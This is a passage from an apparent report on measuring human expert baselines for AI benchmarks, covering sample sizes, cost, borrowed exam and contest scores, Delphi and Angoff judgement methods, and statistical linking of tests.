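| 36 | ±5 points | $64,800 |
| 100 | ±3 points | $180,000 |

The first few experts reduce uncertainty the most. Going from 5 to 19 experts costs about $25,000 and reduces uncertainty by 12 points, while going from 36 to 100 costs $115,000 and reduces it by two points.

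Estimating a high percentile takes more experts than estimating a mean. OpenAI's threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists, so it depends mostly on the scores of the best two or three. If the 12 were a random sample of similar scientists, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none was in the top fifth of the profession. With 19, the chance would fall to 1.4%.

Both kinds of error affect the difference between the model's score and the experts', m − h. Let d be the standard deviation, from question to question, of the gap between the model's result and the experts' average. If A is the margin from having few questions, 1.96 · d/√n, and B is the margin from having few experts, the margin on m − h is about

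√(A² + B²)

If the model gets about half the questions right, 50 points is a plausible value for d. With 108 questions and 19 experts, A is then 9.4 points and B is 7.2, which gives a combined margin of about 12 points. With five experts, the combined margin would be 21 points.

The combined margin depends mostly on the larger of the two errors, so reducing only the smaller one is wasteful. On a test with 33 questions, the error from the limited number of questions (A) is 17 points. Raising the number of experts from 19 to 100 would narrow the combined margin only from about 18.5 points to 17, at more than five times the cost.

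A is smaller if the same questions are hard for the model and the experts. It disappears if the claim is only about these 108 questions, but readers usually care about laboratory troubleshooting in general. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. Developers can average this out cheaply by repeating the test, but an expert who takes the test twice will remember the questions.

How precise a baseline must be depends on the size of the gap between the model and the experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points above the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, and under the assumptions above, five virologists would have been enough to show that it was ahead. On the written ProtocolQA, Astra was within about 3 points of the median scientist, and 108 questions are too few for any affordable panel to settle which was better.

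McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing the number of experts with a power calculation, which gives the number needed to detect a difference of a given size. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 20 experts for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, and over 70 for a gap of 5 points. Both figures ignore the error from having few questions.

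### Cheaper designs

The simplest way to save money is to shorten the test. If all 19 scientists answered the same 36 randomly chosen ProtocolQA questions, their total pay would fall from $34,200 to $11,400. But A would rise from 9.4 to 16 points, and the developer would have to rescore the model on the same 36 questions to keep the comparison fair.

Giving each scientist a different random set of 36 questions is better, because for the same price the group covers the whole test, with six or seven answers to most questions. The margin on the experts' mean grows only from about 7 points to 8, because differences between scientists affect it more than the random choice of questions. For the original $34,200, a developer could instead test 57 scientists on 36 questions each and get a margin of about 4 points, if it could find that many.

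With this design, though, each scientist's score could easily be 13 points above or below what they would get on the full test. This makes the scores more spread out than full-test scores would be, which tends to raise the 80th percentile and make a threshold based on it too lenient.

Assigning questions by specialty, as SecureBio did, keeps experts from wasting time on topics they don't know, but makes their average harder to compare with a model's overall score. If only a few people answer each question, there is also no good way to calculate a consensus score.

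Testing people in stages can save even more expert time on long tasks. For PaperBench, OpenAI kept only the best of three participants after a week. If participants spread 48 hours evenly over four weeks, this takes 72 hours of work per paper instead of 144. It may drop someone who starts slowly but would have finished with the best result. It also gives a 48-hour result only for the participant who led after the first week, so it doesn't show how a typical participant would have done.

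On a question-answering benchmark, a developer could start with five experts and recruit more only if the model's score is close to theirs. The developer should decide in advance when to stop recruiting, because testing for a significant difference twice, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive each time, raises the overall risk to about 8%.

Marking can also cost less if a language model marks answers alongside people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many answers people still need to mark. The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human marks that the model's marks predict. If the model marks a very large number of answers, 100 human marks are about as informative as 100/(1 − R²) would be without the model, which is 200 when R² is 0.5. But developers estimate R² from a small pilot, which may put it too high. If the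 estimate is 0.5 and the true value is 0.3, the 100 marks are only as informative as about 143, and the result is less precise than the developer thinks.

Developers could also share baselines. Ten companies that split the $34,200 would pay $3,420 each, and their results would be easier to compare. Other researchers already reuse METR's human times. Tadepalli used the measured times of 96 tasks to study how quickly AI research could speed up, although only 15 of the tasks were longer than four hours. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without first reasoning step by step, used METR's times for its public tasks.

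A study that borrows a baseline is also limited by whatever that baseline leaves out. METR published a single time for each of those tasks, without a range, so *Think Fast* set its own range of 0.7 to 1.5 times the published figure. For an eight-hour task, that is 5.6 to 12 hours, which is far too narrow if only one person has completed the task. A shared baseline would be more useful if it included every individual result, including failures, and the exact version of the test.

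### Cost, law and secrecy as reasons for having no baseline

Expense is a weak excuse for omitting an expert baseline from a test with short questions. A useful baseline costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a developer can reduce that by giving each expert only some of the questions. The test itself may have cost more to create. Starace and colleagues say each PaperBench checklist took many tens of hours to write. At an assumed 50 hours per checklist and $100 an hour, the 20 checklists would have cost $100,000, several times the likely cost of the human attempts.

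Developers have a better excuse for not reporting a full baseline when tasks take days, because it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and many people will fail the tasks. But PaperBench shows that a developer can test people on a few of the tasks. Its baseline covered four of 20 papers, which leaves a lot of uncertainty, but it was enough to show that o1 fell behind people after about a day of work.

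Lack of time is a good reason to leave out an expert baseline only when the test is new. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often prepare model reports on tight commercial schedules, and recruiting specialists can take weeks. But a developer can test experts before the new model exists and reuse their scores for later models as long as the test doesn't change.

Some fields have few experts, and higher pay won't produce more of them. A developer can then report a small panel's score with a wide margin of error. Even five experts would show whether a model is 30 points ahead.

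Legal limits can make an expert baseline hard to obtain. In McCaslin and colleagues' export-control example, the developer would have to wait for approval and pay for extra physical and digital security. The wait would justify leaving a baseline out of the first report on a new test. It would be a much weaker reason two years later, if the developer were still using the same questions. For some practical tasks, such as making a prohibited substance, the experts would be breaking the law, so waiting would not help.

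Keeping a benchmark's questions secret rarely rules out an expert baseline. The people who wrote and reviewed the questions cannot supply it because they know the answers, but a government institute or another trusted organisation could test vetted specialists on its own premises and publish only their number, qualifications and scores. Each specialist could take a different part of the test so that no participant saw all of it.

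## Human results taken from exams, contests and earlier papers

A developer that has not tested experts can often use human results that already exist. The benchmark's makers may have published a human score, or the questions may come from an exam or contest that thousands of people enter every year. Using an external baseline like this costs almost nothing, so it is the most common substitute for a new one.

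For a fair comparison, a human score taken from an exam, contest or earlier paper must be based on the same questions as the model's score (or a random sample of them), with the same answer format, scoring rule, tools and number of attempts. Readers also need to know who the people were and how they came to take the test, because the model's developer did not choose them.

A comparison can still be useful despite a mismatch if the mismatch is too small to matter or biases the result in a known direction. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti compared o1-preview with the experts' published score on the multiple-choice benchmark ProtocolQA. The experts could use Google, but he could not tell whether the model could. If it could not, the comparison put the model at a disadvantage, which strengthened his argument that it had not clearly failed.

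External baselines also tend to come from public tests, whose questions a model may have seen in training. For BioLP-bench, OpenAI used the published expert average of 38.4%, which o3-mini and later OpenAI models had exceeded by February 2025. OpenAI's *deep research system card* treats the test as contaminated because its questions are public. Letting the deep research model browse the web changed its score by only two points, so it was probably not finding the answers online, but it may still have seen them in training.

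### A virology score of 59%

OpenAI (2024) reported in December that o1 scored 59% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, 18 points above GPT-4o. The model had to choose one answer to each question, and the report included no human score. The following year, SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* presented the Virology Capabilities Test, on which virologists averaged 22.1%. A reader who compared the 59% with the 22.1% would conclude that o1 was 37 points ahead of the experts.

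o1's score cannot be compared with the virologists' because the virologists had to select every true statement, while o1 had to select only one correct option. The sets of questions also differ. SecureBio's contributors wrote over 500 questions, and 322 remained after review, editing and the removal of questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. OpenAI's 350 may include some that SecureBio later dropped.

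Someone who can identify all the true statements in a question would almost certainly be right if asked for only one. On similar questions, the virologists should therefore have scored at least 22% in o1's format, so o1's lead over them was at most about 37 points. But their score sets no useful upper limit on how well they would have done in that format, and if they had scored 70%, o1 would have been behind them.

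In April 2025, OpenAI published a much better match in its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, an "average human baseline" of 40% for 350 SecureBio questions in the single-answer format. o1 beat that baseline by 19 points, about half its lead in the first comparison. With 350 questions, the margin of error on o1's score is about 5 points, so luck with the questions is unlikely to explain the lead.

| Source | Questions | Answer format | Human score | Model scores |
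|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 350 | One answer | None | o1 59%, GPT-4o about 41% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 350 | One answer | 40%, people not described | All above 40% |
| SecureBio, 2025 | 322 | All true statements | 22.1%, virologists | o3 43.8% |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | 350 | All true statements | 22.1%, "domain expert" | All above 22.1% |

OpenAI did not say who the people behind the 40% figure were, which weakens it. o1 was well ahead of the typical expert if they were virologists working in their own areas, but if they were biologists of all kinds, virologists might have scored well above 40%. Other models' results make the first reading more likely. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored 33.6% in the stricter format, ahead of 75% of SecureBio's virologists. This evidence is indirect, but it would be surprising if o1, released two months later, had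 been behind most of them.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* explained that SecureBio had moved to the stricter format and that OpenAI had followed its recommendation. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. In SecureBio's tests for that report, GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, below the 59% that the older o1 had scored in the easier format.

The 22.1% in the August report is also a borrowed score, because it comes from SecureBio's 322 questions and OpenAI used 350. The mismatch is harmless here. If the 322 questions are all among the 350, the virologists' score would have risen only to about 28% even if they had answered the other 28 correctly. That is a small shift compared with the effect of changing the format, which can move a baseline by 20 points or more.

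Even a baseline from the right test can include people who answered very few of its questions. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than every expert who had taken it. SecureBio also placed the model at the 100th percentile on another of its tests, World Class Bio, although one expert who had answered only two questions scored higher.

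### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

Exam results seem to offer a convenient human comparison because so many people take the same exam. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

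The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) identifies a possible source, a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulation. The footnote says that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

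Most people who sit the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three groups other than February candidates.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | About 90th percentile | About 95th | About 69th |
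| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Its rank on the whole exam falls by half because the people around it change.

The first two rows come from published charts, but Martínez had to estimate the other two. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and he worked out the spread from New York's pass rate and pass mark. On this curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those who failed gives GPT-4's rank among those who passed:

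(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

(Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which is the value in his tables for a score of 300, not 298.)

The last row is the closest to an expert baseline because it includes only people who qualified, although they had only just done so. Martínez points out that the exam covers general principles, not the law of any particular state, and that its multiple-choice questions do not resemble a lawyer's work. He also compares GPT-4's training on a huge amount of text to taking a closed-book exam with the book open.

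VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam, his result closely matched theirs. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original study. He is less confident about the score on the written half, because the original researchers did not grade the essays the way official examiners do.

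Grading errors can change GPT-4's percentile a lot because many candidates have scores close to its own. If the essay score was 10 points too high, the total should have been 288. Interpolating in Martínez's tables would then put GPT-4 at about the 51st percentile of first-time candidates and the 28th percentile of those who passed. It would still have passed in most states that use the exam.

"GPT-4 passed the bar exam" is a much safer claim than any of the percentiles. Anyone who quotes a percentile should say which candidates it refers to, because "top 10%" is true only when GPT-4 is compared with a group in which most people had failed the exam before.

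### MMLU's estimated expert score

MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge that nearly every model report included for several years. The expert score usually quoted for it is 89.8%, but no group of experts ever earned that score.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates expert performance on the benchmark. Many of the questions come from real exams. Where results for those exams were available, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Otherwise, they made "an educated guess". They then combined the figures for the different subjects into a single estimate.

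The MMLU result describes an imaginary panel with a very strong candidate sitting each exam. It is much higher than a typical expert's score and far beyond any one person, because nobody is at the 95th percentile in medicine, law and physics at once. It also doesn't account for how these candidates would cope with faults in MMLU's answer key. More than half of the virology questions had errors, so even excellent virologists might have scored well below 90% on that part.

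The guesses add an error to the total that nobody can calculate. If, for example, a third of the subjects relied on guesses that were 6 points too high on average, the total would be 2 points too high.

An error of that size could reverse a claim that a model outperforms experts. In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first to outperform human experts on it. The lead was 0.2 points over an expert figure that was partly guessed. Google had also used a method that draws on 32 sampled answers to each question, and in a more conventional set-up the model scored 83.7%. The announcement was good evidence that Gemini Ultra could answer questions well in many subjects, but it could not show that the model had overtaken experts.

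MMLU's measured human score is much lower than its estimated expert score. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scored 60% would be far above the "human" score but far below the "expert" one, so a report that mentions only one of them is misleading.

An estimated baseline is still useful when the gap is large. A model that scored 45% on MMLU was clearly below strong candidates across the benchmark's subjects, whether their true score was 80% or 90%. When a model scores within about five points of the estimate, the estimate can't show whether the model is ahead.

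### Contest results

Contests have two advantages over old exams. The problems are usually new, so a model tested on the day cannot have memorised them, and the entrants are trying hard to win. But the people who choose to enter are often unusually good at solving short problems quickly. A skilled engineer who never enters programming contests might do badly in one, so the average entrant does not represent the average professional.

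Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, gives each regular entrant a rating based on results against other entrants. If two people have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that the first finishes ahead of the second is about

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

On Codeforces, an entrant rated 2,700 should beat one rated 2,300 about 91% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI put o3's rating at 2,706, which would place it among the strongest regular entrants. OpenAI calculated this rating itself, and o3 did not earn it in the site's contests. Developers usually calculate such ratings by giving a model problems from past contests and comparing its results with the entrants'. The rating depends on how many submissions the model may make and how the developer treats time, since human entrants lose points for being slow.

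The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 shows the difference between an officially graded result and a company's claim. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's solutions.

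Official grading makes Google DeepMind's score more trustworthy, but it does not make the conditions equal. The olympiad's president said the organisers could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. The human comparison is also limited to school students, of whom 67 out of 630 won gold that year. The two models matched some of the best young problem-solvers in the world on six problems, but this does not show how they compare with professional mathematicians, who spend months on questions that may have no neat solution.

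In "capture the flag" security competitions, entrants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI has tested its models on more than 100 public challenges from these competitions, sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 59% of the professional challenges.

OpenAI's own security expert assigned the levels by judging what knowledge each challenge required, so o3's score doesn't show how it compares with professionals. It was far ahead if professionals typically solve 30% of the challenges, but far behind if they solve 90%.

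The models also had more attempts than a human team would, because OpenAI reported pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. The report on deep research, a model that can browse the web, shows how much the rules matter. All four figures are for the professional-level challenges.

| What counted as success for deep research | Share solved |
|---|---|
| At least one success in 12 attempts, with web access | 70% |
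| At least one success in 12 attempts, without web access | 47% |
| A single attempt, with web access | 29.6% |
| A single attempt, with web access, excluding attempts that found hints or solutions online | 17.7% |

The challenges were old enough that people had published solutions, and the model found some of them. After OpenAI removed the affected attempts, web access no longer made a clear difference. Entrants in the original competitions had no published solutions to find, so the first and third rows are unsuitable for comparing the model with those entrants.

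The right number of attempts to count is less clear. A human team can keep trying until time runs out, and it learns from each failure. The model's 12 attempts each started from the beginning, which is more like entering 12 separate teams and giving credit if any succeeds. Counting only one attempt may be too strict, but counting the best of 12 is too generous unless the human score is also the best of 12 teams.

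Even if the human score were fair, competition challenges would cover only part of a security specialist's job. OpenAI notes that entrants know a weakness exists, get a hint about how to start and face little risk if they fail. In April 2025 it tested o3 on two small simulated networks, where the model had to find the weaknesses and combine several steps. The model solved neither without help, although one was meant to be closer to a competition challenge than to a real attack.

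Competition records could provide a proper baseline for the individual challenges. Many organisers publish how many teams solved each one, and a developer could report that figure next to the model's success rate. The figure would understate what the teams could do, because some did not attempt challenges they could have solved. Limiting the comparison to teams that tried the challenge would be fairer, if the organisers recorded which ones did.

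## Expert judgement and other models as reference points

When no exam or contest supplies a human score and nobody has tested experts, a developer can ask experts what score would worry them, or ask them to predict how well people in their field would do. The developer can also compare its model with other models, which requires no experts. STREAM accepts both expert judgement and model comparisons as substitutes for a human baseline under certain conditions, but neither measures what experts score.

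### Thresholds from a Delphi panel

The Delphi method collects experts' opinions anonymously over several rounds, so that the group does not simply follow its most senior or most confident member, as it might if everyone met in one room. An organiser asks each panel member the same question, such as what test score would be a cause for concern, and the members answer privately and give their reasons. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and asks them to answer again. The rounds end when the answers stop changing or the panel reaches a level of agreement that the organiser set in advance. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early application in 1963.

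Suppose five experts first give thresholds of 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 90%. The expert who chose 90% explains that the questions supply details a novice would have to find alone. In the second round, the experts answer 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75%, so the median rises from 55% to 60% and the range halves from 50 points to 25. The panel has now used something only one member had noticed, which is the purpose of the rounds. But closer agreement does not prove that 60% is right, because all five may share a mistaken belief about how test scores relate to real laboratory work.

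McCaslin and colleagues recommend the method and give developers a sample paragraph in which a fictional panel of eight biosecurity experts agrees, after three rounds, that a score of 45–65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. Thresholds like these are judgements about danger. The experts themselves might score 40% or 80% on such a test, so a model that scores 66% would be in the highly concerning range but could be well above or well below expert performance.

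*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi study of 272 experts to compare risks, not to interpret test scores. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) is more relevant to readers of model reports because it uses expert opinion to turn benchmark results into risk estimates. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about its "critical" biology tests for a similar purpose.

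Expert panels have less evidence to draw on in biology than in cybersecurity, where experts can check their judgements against decades of recorded vulnerabilities and breaches. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity experts must reason about attacks that have never happened, and describes Delphi-style panels as the critical source of estimates in biology. It recommends including biological-weapons experts, people who work in biodefence, and biosecurity experts who can relate test scores to real-world danger. It also recommends training panel members in calibration, so that the probabilities they give match how often they are right.

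### Estimating a score with the Angoff method

The Angoff method comes from educational testing, where examiners have used it since 1971 to choose a pass mark. Each judge imagines a candidate who is just good enough to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Judges who find this difficult can instead imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly. The examiners average the judges' estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

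Here is an example with three judges and three questions, each worth one mark.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.10 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.75 |

The pass mark is 1.75 out of 3, or 58%. Judge A alone would have set it at 70% and Judge B at 50%.

For an AI benchmark, the judges could picture a typical virologist instead of a borderline student, and the total would be an estimate of that virologist's score. On a multiple-choice test, they would have to allow for correct guesses.

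There seems to be no published Angoff estimate for an AI benchmark, although the method would be cheap. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, concludes that about 15 judges are enough for a test with 80 or more questions. If 15 judges each spent two minutes per question on ProtocolQA's 108 questions, the work would take 54 hours in total and cost $5,400 at $100 an hour. Having 19 scientists answer the questions would cost about $34,200 at the same rate.

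### How accurate the judges are

Even people who know the test-takers well are poor at predicting how they will perform. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 teachers to predict how their own sixth-grade students would do on a 50-question science test. Their predictions were not very accurate for the students as a whole, and were worse for the borderline students, whose performance judges must estimate in the Angoff method. Specialists predicting how strangers would answer research-level questions are unlikely to do better.

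Judges also disagree about the overall pass mark. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten lecturers at a medical school rated the 120 questions of a second-year exam. All ten had taught the material for at least two years, attended the same training and seen the students' previous grades, but their individual pass marks still ranged from 59% to 81%. Their average estimates correlated at 0.44 with the share of students who answered each question correctly, so they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in difficulty.

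Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023), in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, report a result that looks better, but it only shows whether each judge was consistent from one question to the next. They compared the ratings of eight clinical academics with the exam results of 358 final-year medical students. For each judge, they worked out the ability of a student who would score exactly that judge's pass mark, then calculated that student's chance of answering each question correctly. The judges' estimates differed from these chances by 14 percentage points on average. Because this comparison takes each judge's total as given, it cannot detect a judge who expects too much or too little on every question.

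Putting questions in order of difficulty may be easier than estimating percentages. In a 2004 review of research on the Angoff method, Brandon was reasonably confident that judges rank questions well, but thought their estimates probably missed the actual values too often. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, is more pessimistic about ranking. For six mathematics exams for English school students, each taken by more than 5,000 people, he compared the real results with ratings from judges who only had to say which of two questions was harder. The ratings were about as informative as the results of one student chosen at random, and the results of five students were almost always more informative.

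Questions that Benton's judges considered equally difficult still differed by about 20 points (one standard deviation) in how well students did on them. Some of this error cancels out over a whole test. If the errors are independent and every question is worth one mark, the standard error of the predicted average score on n questions is about

20 / √n

percentage points. For 108 questions this is 1.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4 points. That would be better than the 7-point margin from testing 19 scientists, but it is a best case. The judges' ratings give only an order of difficulty, and Benton turns them into predicted scores using real results from an earlier, similar test. A developer with no expert baseline has no such results. Adding questions also does nothing about judges who are too strict or too lenient throughout. Kassab and colleagues' lecturers rated 120 questions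 each and still ended up 22 points apart.

Marking the rating scale with example questions of known difficulty may help judges estimate difficulty. Hoffman et al. (2010) gave judges such a scale, and the correlation between their ratings and the real difficulty was between 0.65 and 0.73. A developer could make such a scale by having a few experts answer a small part of the benchmark first. Having the judges discuss their estimates and rate again is less promising. According to *Insights into the Angoff method*, a second round is redundant unless the judges receive new data.

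Earlier research that Tavakol and colleagues cite found that judges consistently expect too much of students on hard questions and too little on easy ones. AI benchmarks consist largely of hard questions, so an Angoff estimate of the expert score would probably be too high. For example, virologists scored only 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, which few people would have guessed. If judges had estimated 50%, a model that scored 40% would have looked clearly worse than the experts when it was far ahead of them. In a safety test, underestimating a model relative to experts is more dangerous than overestimating it.

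The US National Research Council called the method fundamentally flawed. Its defenders reply that no other method is as easy, as technically sound and as well researched, and most UK medical schools use it for their final exams. Their defence is stronger for pass marks than it would be for expert baselines. As Tavakol and colleagues note, a pass mark has no true value, because it partly depends on how demanding the institution wants to be. The average score of virologists on a given test does have a true value, so judges' estimates of it can be wrong.

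Benton suggests that test designers might learn more if they replaced their expert judges with the same number of students who answered the questions. This applies even more directly to AI benchmarks, where the judges are the kind of people whose scores the developer wants to know. Fifteen virologists willing to estimate a score could each spend the time answering a sample of the questions instead. The Angoff method is more useful for tests that people cannot legally or safely take.

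Developers could save more money by using a language model as the judge. Kassab and colleagues gave five models the same information as the lecturers, and the models' average pass mark was 68.9%, almost identical to the lecturers' 69.1%. The models' estimates also matched the questions' actual difficulty slightly better than the lecturers' did, with a correlation of 0.55. But the exam was for second-year students, which makes it easy for a current model. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested models on questions from a large reading and writing exam. All of them had trouble identifying the hard questions, and GPT-5.4, one of the most advanced, tended to rate questions as easier than they were. If stronger models underestimate difficulty because they can answer most questions easily, their estimates of expert scores will be too high.

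### Comparing a model with earlier models

Most model reports compare the new model with older ones, which is easy because the developer can run both on the same questions under the same conditions. A clearly better score is good evidence of progress, but it does not show how either model compares with experts.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, does not seem to have an established expert baseline. Suppose three successive models score 10%, 25% and 45% on it. The third model has overtaken specialists if they would score 30% on the questions in their own fields, but it is still far behind if they would score 80%. The models' scores and the apparent rate of progress are the same in both cases.

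An expert baseline for Humanity's Last Exam would also be hard to define, because the exam covers far more subjects than anyone could master. On GPQA, specialists scored nearly twice as high as highly trained people from other fields, and the gap would probably be at least as large on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that scores 45% might therefore outscore any individual who sat the whole exam, yet score lower than a physicist on the physics questions and a historian on the history questions.

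Even the measured progress can be wrong if the test has changed. Leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after Zhai and colleagues corrected the exam's questions and answers. A developer that compared its new model's score on the corrected version with an old model's score on the original would overstate progress by several points.

Comparisons with older models can also hide a gradual rise in dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect, in which increasingly capable comparison models make a worrying level of ability look normal. For example, a developer might see no cause for concern if a model scores at most 5 percentage points higher than the previous one. Starting from 20%, eight releases could reach 60% within this rule. If experts score 45%, the sixth model would outscore them at 50%, but its report would show the same 5-point gain as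 the others.

Something similar could have happened with OpenAI's private test of tacit knowledge in biology. Between 2024 and August 2026, the best score rose from about 69% to 83% (the 2026 score counts refusals as correct). Readers know that it passed the experts' consensus score of 80% only because OpenAI had published that score. A developer without an expert score could at least keep a fixed reference point, such as the score of the first model it tested or a threshold that a panel chose in advance.

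Developers whose models are behind the leading ones can argue that a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available. This argument is reasonable if someone has shown that the stronger model is safe enough and if both are equally easy to misuse. But a weaker model that anyone can download may be easier to misuse, because its developer can't refuse requests or close accounts the way a company can when it runs the stronger model on its own computers.

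A comparison between two models shows how one ranks against experts if the other has already been compared with them. SecureBio found that o3 beat 94% of the virologists who took its test, so a model that clearly outscores o3 on the same version of the test very likely outperforms most virologists too. This result does not carry over to a different test, even one on the same subject, without some way of linking scores on the two tests.

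### Linking two tests through shared models

If experts have taken only one of two tests but several models have taken both, one can use the models' scores to work out how much harder the second test is and predict how the experts would do on it. Exam boards solve a similar problem when they compare this year's exam with last year's. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, cites the usual definition of "equating" as a statistical adjustment that makes scores on different forms of a test interchangeable.

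Many of these methods use item response theory. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance P of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is called the log-odds. A 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0, a 73% chance to log-odds of 1, and an 88% chance to log-odds of 2. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. Because the model takes difficulty into account, someone who gets five out of ten hard questions right can have a higher estimated ability than someone who gets eight out of ten easy ones right.

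If all the questions in a test were equally difficult, the same formula would apply to the whole score. Moving to a harder test would then lower everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so this is only approximately true.

Experts have taken both ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, two tests of finding faults in laboratory protocols, so their scores can show how well linking works. The calculation below is an illustration based on 2024 scores and does not come from a published study.

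| Test-taker | ProtocolQA | Log-odds | BioLP-bench | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (early version) | 48% | −0.08 | 7.1% | −2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 0.12 | 17% | −1.59 |
| o1-preview | 81% | 1.45 | 36% | −0.58 |
| Experts | 79% | 1.32 | to be predicted | |

The Rasch model would use a single shift for everyone, but the shifts for these models range from −1.7 to −2.5. A more flexible method is to draw a straight line through two models' results. For GPT-4o and o1-preview, the slope of the line is

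(−0.58 + 1.59) / (1.45 − 0.12) = 0.76

The experts are 1.20 above GPT-4o on ProtocolQA, so their predicted log-odds on BioLP-bench are

−1.59 + 0.76 × 1.20 = −0.68

This corresponds to a score of about 34%. The experts' measured average was 38.4%, so the prediction was less than 5 points off.

With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the slope is 4.93 and the prediction is

−1.59 + 4.93 × 1.20 = 4.33

This corresponds to about 99%, which is absurd for a test on which experts scored 38%.

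The first prediction worked because the experts' ProtocolQA score lies between the two models' scores and very close to o1-preview's. Whatever the slope, the predicted expert score on the second test had to be near o1-preview's 36%. The second prediction extrapolates from two models only 0.20 apart on ProtocolQA to experts who are six times that distance above the better model, so any error in the slope has a large effect.

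An error is very likely, because the 5-point gap between the two models is about five of ProtocolQA's 108 questions. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-4o scored 57% on ProtocolQA, not 53%. With that figure, the prediction from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 99% to 78%, while the prediction from GPT-4o and o1-preview stays at 34%. Correcting the ProtocolQA scores for guessing barely changes either original prediction.

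When every available model scores well below the experts, returning to the Rasch model's single shift is safer. The average shift for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is −2.1, which predicts a score of 32% for the experts. Using only one of the two models would give 41% or 24%, depending on the model. That range is wide, but it is much closer to the experts' actual score than 99% is.

One accurate prediction is weak evidence that the method is reliable. The two groups of experts also had different levels of training. If the PhD-level scientists who took ProtocolQA would have scored 50% on BioLP-bench, the real error would be 16 points.

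### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Linking assumes that if one test is harder than another for models, it is harder for people by about the same amount. Suppose the second test is 2 units of log-odds harder for models but only 1 unit harder for people. Experts who scored 79% on the first test would then score about 58% on the second, but linking would give an estimate of 34%.

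Recent studies give reasons to doubt this assumption. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models and compared it with human ratings. The rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order. The true agreement may be higher, because human ratings of difficulty can be unreliable, as Benton's results show.

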